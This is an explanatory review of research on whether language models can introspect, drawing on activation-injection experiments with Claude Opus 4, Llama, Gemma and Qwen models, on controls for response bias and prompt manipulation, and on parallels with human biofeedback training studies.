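Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept correctly about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They reported the injection at the start of the answer, before they had written anything that could reveal the concept. They were the most capable models in the study and generally did best. Newer models may do better still, but none of the experiments described here tested the strongest models of late 2026.

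Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to do so by an internal route rather than through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must internally represent that it has a thought before reporting it. If injecting "love" only made the model more likely to write the word "love", the resulting report would fail this fourth requirement. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that any model meets it.

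One of Lindsey's other experiments resembles the studies of false feedback about a recent choice. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of earlier activations, and a false record could produce a false claim about an intention.

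Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations. The models copied out a sentence after being told either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The activation pattern for the word was stronger when they were told to think about it, though it was above its usual level under both instructions. This is good evidence that instructions can change activations while the written sentence stays the same. But the prompt named the target, so the models did not have to find it from their activations.

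### Is it the injection that the model detects?

An injection might just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by also asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections pushed the model towards "yes" on these questions too, so its "yes" when asked about an injected thought is not evidence that it detected the thought. Orne's group had the same problem with trainees who said "alpha" more often whether or not it was present. Much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this bias.

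A model could also respond to anything unusual, wherever it comes from. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with X". When the models could only choose between an injection and nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected some injections with few false alarms, but also classified many of these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third option for manipulated text, neither model could reliably tell injections from manipulated text.

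This suggests that the models detect that something is wrong but not that the problem is inside them. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* makes the related criticism that models often detect an injection but can't identify the concept, and fall back on common words such as "apple". That alone doesn't rule out introspection, since a person can introspect a flutter without knowing that it is their heart. Failing to distinguish an inner change from a strange prompt counts more against introspection, because introspection has to be about one's own mind.

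Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to detect brief injections and could name a concept, "volcano", that had not come up in its training. Singh and colleagues cite a later result by Rivera and Africa, whose trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Such training is much closer to Kamiya's procedure than in-context learning is, because the experimenter knows the right answer on every trial and the training changes the learner. The scores are far above those of Frederick's alpha trainees.

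The high scores don't show whether the training developed a general capacity to introspect. Singh and colleagues worry that it may instead install a new mechanism for this one task. A model could learn, for example, that injected activations are unusually large. Their size would then be a cue in the sense used for human trainees, even though it is inside the model.

### What carries over from the human studies

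The controls for cues carry over almost unchanged. A classifier that sees only the text replaces the observer who knows only the timing of the prompts, and random scores replace sham feedback. Researchers also need to separate the ability to detect a state from the readiness to report it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection of injected concepts and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Singh and colleagues say that adding a single learned pattern to Gemma-3-27B increased its reports of detection by about 75% on new concepts and left most of the underlying computation unchanged. The model had apparently been leaving many injections unreported, much as cautious people leave out heartbeats they are unsure of.

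Altering the state without changing anything else is easier in a model than in a person. Brain stimulation and pacemakers can have other effects that a person might notice. In a model, an experimenter can add one pattern to the activations at one layer and repeat the trial with everything else the same.

Models also have no muscles, breathing or heartbeat to use as cues. The nearest equivalent is the text a model has already written, so Lindsey excludes reports that could rely on it. Unlike muscle tension near the eye, this text is recorded in full, so researchers can check exactly which cues it contains.

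Language models raise a difficulty that human studies don't have. Anyone with a copy of a model can run the same text and read the activations, so an ordinary activation is private only from someone who sees just the text. Song and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues build on, therefore propose a stricter comparison, in which a model's self-report should be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less.

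Every answer a model gives also depends on its activations, even when it is asked whether a film review is favourable. Nobody calls that introspection, because the model is judging the review and not its own activations. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense needs a second process that represents the one producing the answer, and that behaviour alone cannot establish it. They suggest looking for separate circuits and separate kinds of failure, such as a right answer given with the wrong level of confidence. Researchers can search for such circuits directly in a model, whereas in people they have mostly had to rely on confidence ratings and studies of patients with brain damage.

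The biggest difference is that a person trains for hours or days, which changes the connections in their brain, while in-context learning changes no weights. Li and colleagues point out that people and animals have learned to control single neurons over such periods. They suggest that a fairer human comparison would use drugs to block long-term changes in the brain's connections. The alternative is to retrain the model, but then it is essential to test whether what it learns transfers beyond the training task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes such a test for confidence. If training gives Llama-3.1-8B better access to its own uncertainty, what it learns from reporting confidence should also help it decide when to hand a question to someone else. A comparable test for injections would train a model to detect them, then ask it, without further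 feedback, about a state that arose without injection.
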